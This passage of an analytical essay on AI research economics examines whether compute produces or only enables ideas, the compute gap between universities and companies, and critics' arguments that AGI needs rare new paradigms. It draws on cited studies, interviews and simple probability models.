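These cases support the claim that compute makes ideas useful, as it did with the Transformer. This is different from the claim that compute produces ideas. A forecaster who dates convolutional networks to 2012 will credit that period's compute and researchers with an idea from the 1980s. The forecaster will then overestimate the return to research, because some of the gain came from a stock of old ideas that can run out.

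The distinction isn't exact, because someone still has to find out which old ideas have become useful. Researchers had to run large experiments to see how well convolutional networks worked at the scale of AlexNet. Researchers can therefore use experimental compute to learn that an idea works, even if that compute did not produce the idea.

Ideas can also arrive long after the conditions for them are in place. In a passage quoted on the blog (Roughly) Daily, Potter notes that the scientific and technical components of the maser, the microwave device that preceded the laser, had existed for decades before the physicist Charles Townes combined them. A theory that explains discoveries only by shared conditions can't explain such a delay unless it adds that too few people were looking.

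### What multiples reveal about labor, compute and data

Simultaneous discoveries are evidence that progress on an important problem rarely depends on one person, but they don't show how many people a discovery requires. Merton pointed out that historians know who made a discovery but usually not who worked on the same problem and failed. Without knowing how many failed, nobody can calculate how much faster a discovery would have come with twice as many researchers.

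Multiples are also consistent with the older view that technology simply improves with time. If ideas became obvious on a fixed schedule, several groups would still find each one at about the same time, whatever their budgets. To separate the two accounts, a researcher would have to check whether multiples become more common as effort grows. With a fixed pool of ideas, more effort means a higher *m* and more multiples.

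The historical evidence on whether simultaneous discovery has become more common is mixed. Simonton found that it had become more frequent over the centuries, but this may be partly because recent discoveries are better documented. Potter found no clear change between 1800 and 1970, and inventions with two or more successful efforts may even have become less common in the 20th century. If the rate did stay flat, the pool of findable inventions grew about as fast as the effort to find them. But his timeline includes only famous inventions, so it might miss a change among lesser-known ones. Machine learning would be a better place to look, because research effort at the leading companies has been growing about threefold a year. A yearly count of methods that two groups published independently could show whether duplication has grown with that effort.

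Simultaneous discoveries by rival laboratories are hard to attribute to compute, because the laboratories buy similar chips but also read the same papers and hire from the same universities. If a laboratory with a great deal of compute and one with very little reached the same idea together, that would be more informative, because it would suggest that a lack of compute had not been holding back the discovery. R1 and o1 look like such a case, but DeepSeek already knew that o1 worked.

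Data can lead to simultaneous discovery in two ways. A new dataset can make a method possible for everyone at once, much as the discovery of electricity's properties led many inventors to the telegraph and the electric light. A shared benchmark can direct everyone to the same problem. Seven men in four countries discovered stainless steel without knowing of one another, and Potter suggests this happened because corrosion was costly and many people wanted to stop it. When laboratories compete on the same tests, some of their matching discoveries come from having chosen the same goal, and would occur even if each had collected its own data.

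## What does the gap in compute between universities and companies show?

Rival AI companies are too similar for their simultaneous discoveries to show what compute contributes. Comparing companies with universities is more informative, because many university researchers have the same training as company researchers but far fewer chips. If compute drives advances, universities should fall behind in research that needs a lot of it but not in other research.

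The production function predicts how much this gap slows progress. Suppose a company team and a university team have the same number of equally skilled people, but the company team has five times the compute. If λ is 1 and the exponent on compute is two-thirds, as the spending of AI companies suggests, the university team makes about 34% as much progress (5^(−2/3)). If the exponent is 0.2, the value Douglas and Verstyuk used, it makes about 72% as much. Nobody has measured the output of matched teams like these. Researchers have instead tracked who trains large models, who publishes on which topics and whose papers are cited.

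### What academics have to work with

In *$100K or 100 Days*, Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues (2024) asked 50 academic researchers at 35 institutions what hardware they could use for a single experiment. The typical answer was four GPUs, the chips most AI researchers use, for a few days at a time. About 10% had access to H100s, the newest type, and 85% had no budget for cloud computing. The sample is small and came from social media and academic chat groups.

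Four A100 chips, a common type in universities, could do about 7.5 × 10^20 FLOPs in a week at full speed. That is about 19 times the compute of the experiments in the Transformer paper, but less than a millionth of what the largest training runs now use. Real training is slower. In tests by Khandelwal and colleagues, estimates of this kind were about six times too optimistic for ordinary settings.

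The hardware in published papers has improved more slowly than the largest training runs have grown. Chen, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact*, studied papers from three leading conferences on natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with text. The combined speed of the GPUs in the median paper rose from 91 trillion operations per second in 2020 to 1,248 trillion in 2025, or about 1.7-fold a year, while the training compute of notable models grew about fourfold a year. The GPU figures don't account for how long the researchers ran the hardware, and they cover only papers that reported their GPUs, including papers by companies.

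*The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues, 2024) compared academic and company teams using papers from the 2021 meeting of NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. Teams with company authors reported hardware about five times as powerful as academic teams did. Around 30% of the company teams had better hardware than the best-equipped academic team, but others had hardware no better than a typical academic team's.

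### Who trains the large models

The gap is much wider for large models. From a dataset of about 650 notable models, Besiroglu and colleagues examined the quarter of them that used the most compute for their time. Academic laboratories built about 65% of these models in the early 2010s and about 10% by the early 2020s. In 2022, companies working alone built about 81%. Besiroglu and colleagues left out models that were notable only because many people used them, since companies can reach customers more easily than universities can.

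Of the 23 models with more than a billion parameters released in 2022, companies alone built 16 and universities alone built one. The largest model of this general kind from an academically led team was ProtT5-XXL, which was trained on protein sequences using supercomputers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. Its training used less than 1% of the compute used for the largest company model.

More recent counts show no recovery in universities' share of notable models. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) reports that companies produced nearly 90% of notable models in 2024 and that Epoch AI identified none from universities. The industry share has since passed 90%, according to the *AI Index Report 2026* (Stanford HAI, 2026).

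The zero for universities does not rule out university work on notable models. Our World in Data's *Affiliation of research teams building notable AI systems, by year of publication* (2026) counts a model as a collaboration only if at least 30% of its authors come from universities and at least 30% from companies, so a company model with a few university authors counts as an industry model. BOND's *Trends in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) repeats a caution from an earlier Stanford report that academic papers may take years to gain recognition, so some recent university models could still join the list.

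### What academics study instead

To see whether academics had also left compute-intensive topics, Besiroglu and colleagues examined about 1.2 million papers from 2012 to 2021 in the 25 largest subfields of machine learning. They counted compute-related terms such as "GPU" and "large-scale" in the abstracts. A 10% rise in these terms in a subfield was associated with a 1.73% fall in the share of its papers written by academics alone. The fall was 2.43% in natural language processing and 2.76% in language modeling.

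The choice of terms weakens this result. Besiroglu and colleagues drew them from the abstracts of papers that presented very large models, so the list includes "GPT", "Megatron" and "Gshard", the names of OpenAI, Nvidia and Google systems. A topic where companies publish more will contain more of these words, whether or not a lack of compute kept academics out. Besiroglu and colleagues report that the pattern holds under reasonable changes to the list, but any list drawn from abstracts measures what people write about rather than the compute they use.

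The shift toward models built by companies is easier to see. Google released BERT for anyone to download in 2018. The number of NeurIPS papers that studied BERT or its close relatives rose from 20 in 2019 to 65 in 2021, almost 3% of that year's papers. Researchers can study or adapt a downloaded model without paying for the pretraining.

*The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found the same division of labor in papers on foundation models, large models that others adapt to many tasks. Only 13.3% of the papers from 2022 to 2024 focused on pretraining, the only stage that used significantly more GPUs than the others. About 49% studied how trained models run, and 36% studied post-training. The papers most often used Meta's Llama models, which anyone can download.

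Academics still do most of the published research. Of the papers, 4,851 had a senior author at a university and 1,425 had one at a company. The median accepted paper reported using four GPUs, but the true number is probably higher. Hao and colleagues were able to compare some of the papers with survey responses, and 46% of those papers' first authors said they had used more GPUs than they reported, partly for experiments left out of the paper.

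### The 2012 ImageNet contest as a test

All of these trends could have other causes, so Ahmed and Wahed (2020), in *The De-democratization of AI*, looked for an event that suddenly made compute more valuable. They chose AlexNet's victory in the 2012 ImageNet contest, which surprised the field by showing how useful GPUs were for training neural networks.

The study covered 171,394 papers from 57 leading computer science conferences between 2000 and 2019. Ten were AI conferences, and the other 47 were on subjects that deep learning had barely touched. For each AI conference, a statistical program built a comparison from the other conferences that matched its history before 2012, to estimate what the AI conference would have looked like without the deep learning boom.

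The table shows how many more or fewer papers each group published per AI conference per year than the comparison predicts. The first column counts a paper for every group with at least one author on it. The second divides each paper among its authors. The table groups universities by QS World University Ranking.

| Group | Any author | Divided among authors |
|---|---|---|
| 46 large technology companies | +44 | +22 |
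| All companies | +47 | +26 |
| Universities ranked 1–50 | +40 | +18 |
| Universities ranked 51–100 | +4 (not significant) | −6 |
| Universities ranked 101–200 | 0 (not significant) | −6 |
| Universities ranked 201–300 | −14 | −12 |
| Universities ranked 301–500 | −6 | −7 |

Ahmed and Wahed checked that the method doesn't find effects where there should be none. Software engineering conferences showed no jump after 2012, and moving the assumed date of the shock to 2009 produced no significant effect. The results also held with a university ranking from 2011, which the deep learning boom could not have influenced. However, companies may have moved researchers from other subjects into AI, which would lower their output in the comparison fields and make the effect look too large. Ahmed and Wahed argue that companies were instead cutting back on published research in general.

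The study gives good evidence that the deep learning boom changed who publishes in AI. It gives much weaker evidence that compute was the reason, because the boom also raised the value of large datasets and of the few people who knew how to train neural networks. Ahmed and Wahed tried to isolate the effect of compute using OpenAI's yearly figures for the compute used by the best-known models. But there is only one figure per year, the same for every company and university, so anything else that rose in AI after 2012, such as researchers' salaries, would produce much the same result.

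The gains of the top 50 universities suggest that compute was not the only thing that mattered. Ahmed and Wahed describe elite universities as short of compute too, yet the top 50 gained almost as many papers as the large technology companies. Their joint papers with companies rose by 26 per conference per year, which would account for about two-thirds of the gain. Ahmed and Wahed suggest that the companies supplied compute and data and the universities supplied people who understood deep learning. If so, some academics' expertise gave them access to compute that their universities could not buy.

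### Compute or talent?

Companies have also hired many AI researchers. In a 2023 *Science* article, introduced in MIT IDE's *The Growing Influence of Industry in AI Research*, Ahmed, Wahed and Neil Thompson report that the share of new AI PhDs from North American universities who went to industry rose from 21% in 2004 to almost 70% in 2020. Companies' hiring of AI faculty rose eightfold after 2006. They conclude that companies now dominate compute, data and skilled researchers, and Brookings' *What should be done about the growing influence of industry in AI* attributes industry's influence to the same three inputs.

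Researchers leave universities for higher pay, but they may also leave because companies have more chips. If so, comparing only equally talented teams would understate the effect of compute, because it leaves out the talent that compute attracted. The effect would be overstated if we compared all teams regardless of talent, since some of the talent came for the money.

The flow of researchers from universities to companies may be changing. A summary of Stanford's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026 (9th edition)* (2026) reports that the number of new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada rose by 22% between 2022 and 2024, and that the new graduates took jobs in academia rather than industry. Industry's share of notable models has not fallen, which fits the view that people alone can't close the gap, though a few years of new graduates could hardly offset two decades of departures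 in any case.

Companies' secrecy is a poor explanation for the early decline. The United Nations University (UNU) names OpenAI, Anthropic and Google among the developers that no longer disclose details such as training code and dataset sizes. But the academic share of large models had already collapsed by the early 2020s, while companies were still publishing work as important as the Transformer and BERT. Secrecy could make it harder for academics to catch up now. It also makes the gap look smaller in counts of papers, which leave out unpublished company research. Companies share less even in the work they publish. In a sample of 94 NeurIPS papers that introduced new models, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated that an all-company team was about 32 percentage points less likely to release its code than an all-academic team.

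Private data probably mattered more for products like search and recommendations than for pretraining language models, since universities could download public web pages too. A difference in engineering staff is harder to rule out as an explanation. Large training runs need specialists who can split a model across many chips and handle hardware failures, whereas a PhD student often works alone or in a small team. Leading company papers on language often discuss these engineering problems, but most leading academic papers do not.

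Khandelwal and colleagues estimated how long a university group would need to train Pythia-1B, an open language model with a billion parameters, on four A100 chips. Training would take 41 days with default settings and 18 days with the best combination of existing speed and memory techniques. Better engineering of this kind, a speedup of about 2.3 times, makes a small pretraining experiment possible for a well-equipped group, but it is far too small to offset a million-fold gap in compute. Engineering skill also depends on compute, because a university without a large cluster has little reason to employ people who can run one. In the survey, 41% of respondents said that their cluster could not train one model across several machines.

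The most direct evidence that compute itself is scarce comes from researchers who stayed at universities and could not get enough of it. According to the *Science* article, academic demand for GPUs on Canada's national research platform grew 25-fold after 2013, and the platform recently met only about 20% of that demand. Most respondents to the survey by Khandelwal and colleagues said they would run more expensive experiments if they had the hardware. Both sources measure how much compute researchers want when it costs them little or nothing, which is more than they would buy. Neither source measures how many more discoveries academics would make with more compute.

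The best estimate that holds talent roughly constant is the 2022 comparison of computer vision papers, in which 1% more compute went with less than 0.2% more progress. Chen and colleagues' study of language papers also suggests a modest effect. Each year from 2020 to 2023, the 20% of papers with the most GPU power accounted for 84% to 90% of the total reported power but only 27% to 32% of citations. After accounting for year, conference and topic, papers with ten times the GPU power ranked 3.5 percentile points higher in citations. GPU power explained less than half a percent of the variation between papers.

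Both studies include only published papers, so they leave out projects that teams dropped because they had too few chips. The comparison therefore misses the strongest way compute could matter. Only 38.5% of the papers that Chen and colleagues collected reported both the type and number of GPUs.

### Methods from universities

University groups have nonetheless produced methods that AI companies use widely. In 2022, Tri Dao and colleagues, mostly at Stanford University, introduced FlashAttention. It gives the same result as standard Transformer attention but rearranges the calculation so the chip moves less data between its slow and fast memory. Khandelwal and colleagues treat it as a "free-lunch" method that any developer should switch on.

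Direct preference optimization, which Rafael Rafailov and colleagues at Stanford published in 2023, adjusts a trained model to favor the answers people prefer. It uses a single, simpler calculation in place of the earlier method's two steps, which were training a second model to predict those preferences and then using reinforcement learning.

State-space models are a more ambitious example. They carry a fixed-size summary forward as they process text, instead of going back to every earlier word. Albert Gu of Carnegie Mellon and Tri Dao, by then at Princeton, introduced the best-known version, Mamba, in 2023.

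These methods suit groups with few chips in different ways. A researcher can measure the speed gain from FlashAttention in a short run on one machine. Direct preference optimization starts from a model that somebody else has pretrained. Mamba is an alternative to the Transformer itself, so its value depends on how well it works at large scale. Khandelwal and colleagues estimate that retraining the 2.8-billion-parameter version of Mamba would take 133 days on four A100s, even with the best settings. A university group can invent such a design but would struggle to prove that it is worth using in the largest models.

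Three successes are too few to estimate how often academics succeed, but they are consistent with Barnett's finding that eight H100 chips would have been enough to develop about half of the published pretraining methods he studied. University researchers seem to contribute ideas that they can test with little compute, or that others then test for them. This role is not necessarily less important than building the largest models. For example, FlashAttention speeds up every Transformer that uses it, including those of companies with a million times the compute of its inventors.

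### Public compute programs

Governments have responded to the gap by buying compute for researchers. If compute is the main obstacle, these programs should help universities regain ground. So far, the published figures mostly concern how many people the programs have reached.

According to Allen and Taufer, a pilot of the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR), an American program that gives researchers access to computers, supported about 900 research teams and educators in its first two and a half years. In September 2026, the National Science Foundation (NSF) awarded $35 million for a permanent operations center to run the program. Even if all of that money went to H100 GPUs instead, at the price of about $30,000 each that Khandelwal and colleagues give, it would buy fewer than 1,200, well short of the number DeepSeek used for one final training run.

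Switzerland planned more compute relative to its size. In 2024, Khandelwal and colleagues confirmed that the country's universities would soon share 10,000 H100s. These chips could train a model like DeepSeek-V3, but a run of 10^27 FLOPs would take all of them more than three years, even at full speed.

Large public investment can change who trains models. Besiroglu and colleagues observe that Chinese research organizations built a notable share of the large models developed outside industry, and that the government-backed Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence offers an unusual amount of money and compute. It also offers researchers jobs, so this case doesn't separate the effect of compute from that of talent either.

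Public compute often goes to the universities that already have the most. Allen and Taufer report that researchers at the most research-intensive American universities made up about 71% of the users of shared national computing resources between 2014 and 2023, and used roughly three-quarters of the computing time. Applying for compute takes time and administrative help, which smaller universities lack. A position paper for a 2026 conference, *Machine Learning Community Must Treat Compute Inequality as a First-Class Research Problem*, argues that cheaper hardware and occasional cloud credits won't solve the problem on their own. It also proposes separate benchmark tracks for research with little compute.

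It is also unclear how much compute academics need. An NSF workshop report, *Envisioning National Resources for Artificial Intelligence Research* (2024), says that many need 4 to 8 GPUs for interactive work and that few need hundreds for weeks. But researchers who have adapted to small budgets plan small projects, so their present needs may be a poor guide to what they would do with more compute.

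These programs could provide the evidence the other studies lack. If an agency receives more good proposals than it can support, it could choose among them by lottery. Comparing the winners with the losers a few years later would show what compute adds for researchers of similar ability. I doubt any other design would separate compute from talent as cleanly.

### Who can contribute

Compute determines who can train the largest models. Universities have almost stopped training them because they have far less hardware than companies, and better engineering makes up only a small part of the difference. The loss of researchers and lower pay also contributed to the decline, but a university with four chips could not train a model that takes 10^27 FLOPs even if it kept all its researchers.

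The claim is much weaker for AI research as a whole. Academics publish most of the papers on foundation models, usually using a few GPUs, and some of their methods have become standard. But much of this work depends on companies releasing their models. If companies stopped, academics could no longer study current models, and their lack of compute would exclude them from far more research than it does now.

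### How fast the field moves

Universities' falling share of large models doesn't show whether the field as a whole has sped up. The share would drop from 65% to 10% if companies added many new models, or if they replaced the universities' models with their own. Citation ranks don't show it either, because Chen and colleagues rank each paper against others on the same topic from the same year. If every team had ten times the GPUs, the average rank would stay the same.

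The pace of AI progress depends on how compute is divided between universities and companies as well as on how much there is. Suppose two teams of equal size and skill have 100 chips and 1 chip, and each team's progress is proportional to its chips raised to the power two-thirds. Together they produce 21.5 + 1 = 22.5 units of progress. With 50.5 chips each, they would produce 27.3, or about 21% more. In this model, the gap slows the field because the better-equipped team's last chips add less progress than they would at the other team.

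The result reverses if useful experiments have to be large. If an experiment needs 60 chips, the equal split produces nothing, and the field does better with all the chips in one place. How the divide affects the pace of progress therefore depends on whether near-frontier experiments are the bottleneck, which is unresolved.

Concentration of compute may also delay the checking of results. Khandelwal and colleagues give the example of CLIP, an OpenAI model that learned to match images with text. Researchers first credited its success to a particular training objective, and about three years passed before controlled experiments showed that they had overestimated the objective's role. If more groups had had enough compute, they might have found this sooner, and researchers might have spent less time building on the wrong explanation.

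## Do rare conceptual ideas depend on inputs?

Academics and small teams at companies have developed widely used methods with only a few chips. Some researchers conclude that compute and staff mostly help developers exploit ideas they already have, and that the next major idea will come when someone happens to think of it. If so, a production function could describe how an existing approach improves, but could not predict when a better one will replace it.

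### The critics' case

The philosopher Karl Popper gave a general version of this argument in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957). He wrote that "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow", because anyone who could describe a future discovery in full would already have made it. He concluded that no scientific method can predict the course of history, since new knowledge changes it.

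Popper's argument that we can't predict future knowledge rules out describing the next Transformer in advance, but not estimating the average pace of discovery. He accepted predictions about what would happen under stated conditions, and gave economic theories as an example. A production function makes predictions of this kind, so critics need a further reason to think the pace of discovery doesn't depend on effort.

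In Dwarkesh Patel's November 2025 interview *Ilya Sutskever*, Sutskever, who co-wrote the AlexNet paper, co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence (SSI), called 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling. Scaling began when GPT-3, OpenAI's large language model of 2020, convinced companies that more compute and data in a larger network would reliably give better results. Sutskever now thinks that training data is running out and that another 100-fold increase in scale would improve the models but not transform them. "So it's back to the age of research again, just with big computers," he said.

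Sutskever thinks current models can't learn as much from a little experience as people can. A teenager, for example, can learn to drive in about ten hours. Evolution may explain some of this ability, since our ancestors needed good vision and movement, but it can't have prepared people for mathematics or programming, which they also learn efficiently. He infers that the brain uses some learning principle that AI researchers have yet to apply. He said he had ideas about it but could not discuss them freely, and he expected it to take 5 to 20 years to build a system that learns as well as a person.

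Other critics disagree about how much has to change. The blogger Scott Alexander summarizes two of their positions in his 2026 Astral Codex Ten essay *New Paradigms Won't Save You*. The AI pioneer Yann LeCun thinks that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to do almost any intellectual work people can, may come from deep learning but not from language models. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus expects a combination of deep learning and something else. In *Does AI really need a paradigm shift?*, Marcus answered "Probably so" when asked whether AI needs a new basic approach.

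Steven Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 1*, goes much further. He expects language models never to reach AGI and thinks researchers have yet to discover a "simple(ish) core of intelligence". His evidence is the human cortex, which consists of about 100 million similar units and learns everything from speech to running a company. The genome that specifies the brain is small, so the brain's learning method can't be very complicated. Byrnes guesses that a system using this method could train to human level on something like one gaming computer's graphics chip. He thinks that once such a system showed impressive results, it might need at most 30 person-years of further research to surpass people in nearly every field. He expects the discovery to come from researchers who test toy models and publish their work, so the budgets of the largest companies would be of little use in predicting its date.

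Some of these critics have since adjusted their positions. In the interview, Sutskever discussed how the current approach might "stall out". According to The Decoder (2025), he later clarified that scaling will keep improving models and won't stall, but that "something important" will still be missing. François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI puzzle test, said in 2025 that he had shortened his AGI forecast from about ten years to about five. Byrnes has kept his view, and in July 2026 he added a note to his essay arguing that language models' long series of improvements reflects their dependence on data and compute, a dependence that a brain-like system would not share.

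These arguments combine three claims: important ideas are rare; money and people go into the current approach, so effort on alternatives doesn't grow; and some ideas need years of thought by one person, which adding colleagues can't shorten. A forecaster who predicts progress from total inputs can accept that ideas are rare, but not the other two claims.

### Rare ideas can still come sooner with more effort

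If researchers have a 2% chance of finding a particular idea each year and their effort stays constant, their chance of finding it within four years is 1 − 0.98^4, or about 8%.

Now suppose that effort triples every year and that the rate of discovery rises in proportion. The rate after *t* years is *h* · 3^t, where *h* is 0.0202, the constant rate that would give a 2% chance per year. Adding up the rate over time gives:

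chance by year t = 1 − exp(−h · (3^t − 1) / ln 3)

After four years, the chance is about 77%. The last column of the table shows the result if λ, the exponent on research effort, is 0.5, which means tripling effort raises the rate of discovery only 1.7-fold.

| Years | Constant effort | Effort triples yearly, λ = 1 | Effort triples yearly, λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 4% | 3% |
| 2 | 4% | 14% | 7% |
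| 3 | 6% | 38% | 14% |
| 4 | 8% | 77% | 25% |
| 5 | 10% | 99% | 42% |

Nobody knows the starting chance for any real idea, but this uncertainty matters less when effort grows rapidly. With λ at 1, if the starting chance were 0.1% instead of 2%, researchers would need 6.0 years instead of 3.3 to reach even odds of success. With constant effort, they would need almost 700 years instead of 34.

The result depends on how long the growth lasts. If effort tripled each year for two years and then stayed at nine times its original level, the chance of success within four years would be about 40%. The example also assumes that the idea doesn't get harder to find as researchers rule out the easy places to look.

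Alexander makes a similar argument without measuring effort. He supposes that AGI requires a new paradigm and uses Lindy's law to estimate how long researchers would take to find one. Lindy's law is a rule of thumb that the longer something has lasted, the longer it will probably continue. By this rule, if nine years have passed since the Transformer, the chance that at least *x* more years pass before an equally important idea is 9 / (9 + *x*). This gives a 25% chance of such an idea within three years and a 50% chance within nine. For an advance as large as deep learning, which he dates to 2010, the same calculation gives a 25% chance within about five years.

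Alexander acknowledges that the easiest ideas may already be gone, but argues that fields usually attract enough additional researchers to keep the time between advances roughly constant. The landmarks he lists include multilayer networks in 1967, deep learning in 2010, the Transformer in 2017, training on human feedback in 2022 and step-by-step reasoning in 2024. The gaps between these shrink from 43 years to 7, 5 and then 2. Growing effort could explain this, but so could a tendency to remember recent advances better. The list leaves out backpropagation and convolutional networks, which researchers developed or popularized in the 1980s.

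Lindy's law gives a very different answer if we count effort instead of years. If effort had doubled every year since 2017, about half of all the effort since the Transformer would have come in the past year. The rule would then predict a 50% chance of another idea of that importance within about one more year, and it would have made nearly the same prediction every year since 2019. If no such idea has appeared, then either ideas have become much harder to find or most of the additional effort went into something else. A defender of the production function could reply that reasoning models were such an idea.

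### Effort that stays with the current approach

Sutskever thinks scaling "sucked out all the air in the room", so companies all began to do the same thing and there are now more companies than ideas. Chollet made a similar complaint in 2024, saying that OpenAI had set back progress toward AGI by five to ten years because leading companies stopped publishing their research and because excitement about language models drew attention away from everything else.

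Companies have a good reason to behave this way. A manager can roughly predict what the company will get from buying more chips for a known recipe, but open-ended research may produce nothing.

If the critics are right about this, the idea production function may still hold, but only if *F* counts the effort that goes into new approaches, and total staff and chips would be a poor measure of that effort. But if total effort triples every year, effort on new approaches stays flat only if its share of the total falls threefold every year. A share that started at 30% would be below 0.4% four years later. If the share only halved every year, effort on new approaches would still grow 1.5-fold a year, and the four-year chance in the earlier example would be about 18%.

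No company publishes how it divides its research between improving current methods and looking for replacements. The available evidence suggests that the share spent on replacements is small but the total amount is growing. SSI has raised $3 billion, according to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025), and LeCun left Meta in late 2025 to start a company to pursue his own alternative. Byrnes writes that researchers have spent decades and billions of dollars trying to work out how the cortex learns. This weakens the claim that nobody is looking, but also suggests that the problem is hard.

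Researchers have also proposed many replacements for the Transformer, including Mamba. Several perform about as well, but none has clearly displaced it. One interpretation is that the search has been thorough and a new design would bring little improvement. Byrnes would say these designs are too similar, since they all learn mainly by predicting human-written text.

Alexander expects companies to redirect their effort to a new paradigm if they need one. As long as scaling works, they have no reason to risk money on that. If it stopped working, they would spend a few months trying the proposals they already had, then scale up whichever worked best. They would already own the chips, so they could skip most of the five years that passed between the Transformer and ChatGPT.

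The shift from pretraining to reinforcement learning partly supports this prediction. Sutskever describes it as a change from one kind of scaling to another, and he had heard that companies were using more compute for reinforcement learning than for pretraining. But reinforcement learning was decades old, and companies were applying it to existing language models, so the shift is weaker evidence that they could quickly find an idea that nobody has had yet.

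Companies may also be unable to improve the current approach indefinitely. Cunningham and colleagues point out that some algorithms have little room for improvement. If a program uses half of a chip's theoretical speed, it can become at most twice as fast on that chip. They also consider a training process with two parts that each use 50 units of compute. If researchers make one part 100 times as efficient, the total falls only from 100 units to 50.5. Research may therefore produce a burst of progress that ends when the unimproved part uses most of the compute. A new paradigm could matter because it removes that part.

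### Ideas that need years of thought

Adding researchers may not help if an idea has to develop in one person's mind. Andrew Wiles worked on Fermat's Last Theorem largely alone for about seven years before he announced a proof in 1993. A hundred mathematicians could not have finished it in a month by dividing up the work.

Sutskever's account of his own work partly supports this view. He relies on a strong belief about how AI should work, partly inspired by the brain, which keeps him going when experiments contradict it. A failed experiment may mean the idea is wrong or the program has a bug, and the data often can't show which. A researcher without such a belief may give up too early. When Patel asked what would happen if a company had many copies of Sutskever working at once, he expected diminishing returns, because a field benefits more from people who think differently.

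This is an argument for a low λ. If λ were 0, additional effort would have no effect, and the chance of finding the idea would stay at about 8% over four years. But an idea can require long periods of thought without λ being 0. Suppose an idea takes five years of one person's attention, and each person who tries has a small chance of success. If more people try, it is more likely that one of them succeeds, but only after five years. Additional researchers would help unless only one particular person could have the idea or everyone followed the same line of thought.

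The history of AI provides more evidence against this claim than for it. The Transformer paper had eight authors, who built on a method for relating words to one another that other researchers had published in 2014. Different researchers also often make the same discovery at about the same time, which suggests that important ideas rarely depend on one mind. But these records cover only ideas that someone has found. An idea that needs ten years of unfashionable work might still be missing because nobody has done the work.

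A related objection to Byrnes is that someone would already have found a much more powerful approach if it existed. He replies that people sometimes miss simple and valuable ideas for a long time, such as wheels on suitcases and the original design of Bitcoin. Mathematicians have not proved the Riemann Hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, despite a $1 million prize, though a proof may look simple once someone finds it. These examples show that a simple idea can be hard to find, but they don't show that twice as many people looking would have taken just as long.

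### The few chips behind AlexNet and the Transformer

Sutskever's main evidence that new ideas don't need the largest computers is that researchers developed earlier ideas with little compute. He and his colleagues built AlexNet with two GPUs. The Transformer paper's experiments used 8 to 64 GPUs from 2017, which he guesses equal about two of today's. He also suggests that o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, did not use an especially large amount of compute.

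A successful run is only part of the field's search. Suppose 200 teams each test a different idea on eight chips, and one idea works. The successful team used eight chips, but the field used 1,600. If only 100 teams had tried, the chance of finding that idea would have been half as large, though the successful run would still have used eight chips. A history of successful projects, such as Barnett's list, leaves out the other 199 teams.

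This reply supports the importance of total effort better than the importance of compute. If each attempt takes only eight chips, a company with 100,000 chips can run far more attempts than its researchers can think of. People with ideas would then be the scarce input, and more chips would add little. Sutskever similarly says that researchers in the 1990s had good ideas but computers too small to demonstrate them convincingly, whereas compute is now plentiful compared with ideas. In production function terms, ideas and compute are complements, and the scarce input has changed from compute to ideas.

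Patel objected that the Transformer became standard only after researchers had tested it with more and more compute. He asked how SSI, if it had 50 ideas, would know which one was the next Transformer. Sutskever agreed about the Transformer's history but said the gap in research compute between SSI and larger companies is smaller than their budgets suggest, because larger companies use much of their compute to serve customers and divide the rest among many projects. Patel pointed to public estimates that OpenAI alone was spending $5 billion to $6 billion a year on experiments, more than SSI had raised in total. Sutskever also argued that a company doing something truly different doesn't need the largest scale to prove it works. This is plausible for an idea with an enormous advantage, but much less so for one whose advantage appears only in large models.

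Cheaper compute may also help people outside the large companies. According to estimates in one reply to Byrnes's essay, training with as much computation as a human brain performs in a lifetime, perhaps 3 × 10^23 FLOPs, cost about $200,000 in 2025 and would cost about $30,000 in 2030. If a brain-like method exists, far more people will be able to afford to test candidates for it, so growth in an input would bring even Byrnes's basement discovery sooner.

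### How uneven are advances?

More research effort could produce more major ideas even if a few ideas account for most of the progress, just as people who buy more lottery tickets win more on average even if a few prizes are huge. But uneven advances make forecasts less reliable. If the field finds a major idea every five years on average, at random times, it has about a 14% chance of finding none in a decade and about a 14% chance of finding four or more. A forecaster who knows the exact average could still be far off about the next ten years.

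The economist Robin Hanson argues that progress usually comes from many small steps. He uses the term "lumpiness", which Bergal (2019) explains as how much a field depends on a few big improvements instead of a slow, steady trickle. In his Overcoming Bias post *How Deviant Recent AI Progress Lumpiness*, he cites a large literature on innovation that finds most of the value in small improvements. He allowed in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* that bigger advances come once in a while. In *What are reasonable AI fears* (2023), he still described very lumpy technical advances as "quite rare".

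Hanson proposed using citation counts to test whether AI advances are unusually lumpy, assuming that bigger advances earn more citations. An article in *Science* had reported that the distribution of citations is nearly the same in most disciplines once each paper's count is divided by the average for its field and year. If AI advances were unusually lumpy, AI papers should deviate from this pattern, but Hanson expected that they would not. When a reader objected that companies keep some advances secret, the reply on Overcoming Bias was that people who call AI progress lumpy point to published results, so published papers are enough for the test.

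The test has two weaknesses. Hanson noted that citations might reflect a paper's rank within its field instead of the size of its contribution, so the most important paper in a slow field could earn about as many citations, relative to the average, as the most important paper in a fast one. The common pattern is also quite uneven, so AI could match every other field and still depend heavily on a small share of its papers. The pattern is lognormal, meaning the logarithm of citations has a bell-shaped distribution. If that logarithm has a standard deviation of 1.1, the top 1% of papers receive about 11% of all citations and the bottom half about 14%.

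The best evidence that progress is uneven comes from MIT FutureTech, which attributes about nine-tenths of measured efficiency gains to two innovations, the Transformer and the Chinchilla rule. Only the Transformer resembles the kind of conceptual leap the critics have in mind. The Chinchilla rule came from hundreds of training runs and would have been very difficult to find with a few chips. A small number of ideas can therefore dominate progress and still depend on large inputs.

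The steady growth of algorithmic efficiency seems to favor Hanson's view, but this is weak evidence because most estimates assume a constant rate.

Even a real jump in capability need not come from one big idea. Steady effort can produce sudden results when a system needs all its parts before it works. A reader of Hanson's post gave the first nuclear bomb as an example. It required many separate improvements, none of which produced any yield alone, but together they took the yield from zero to 22 kilotons.
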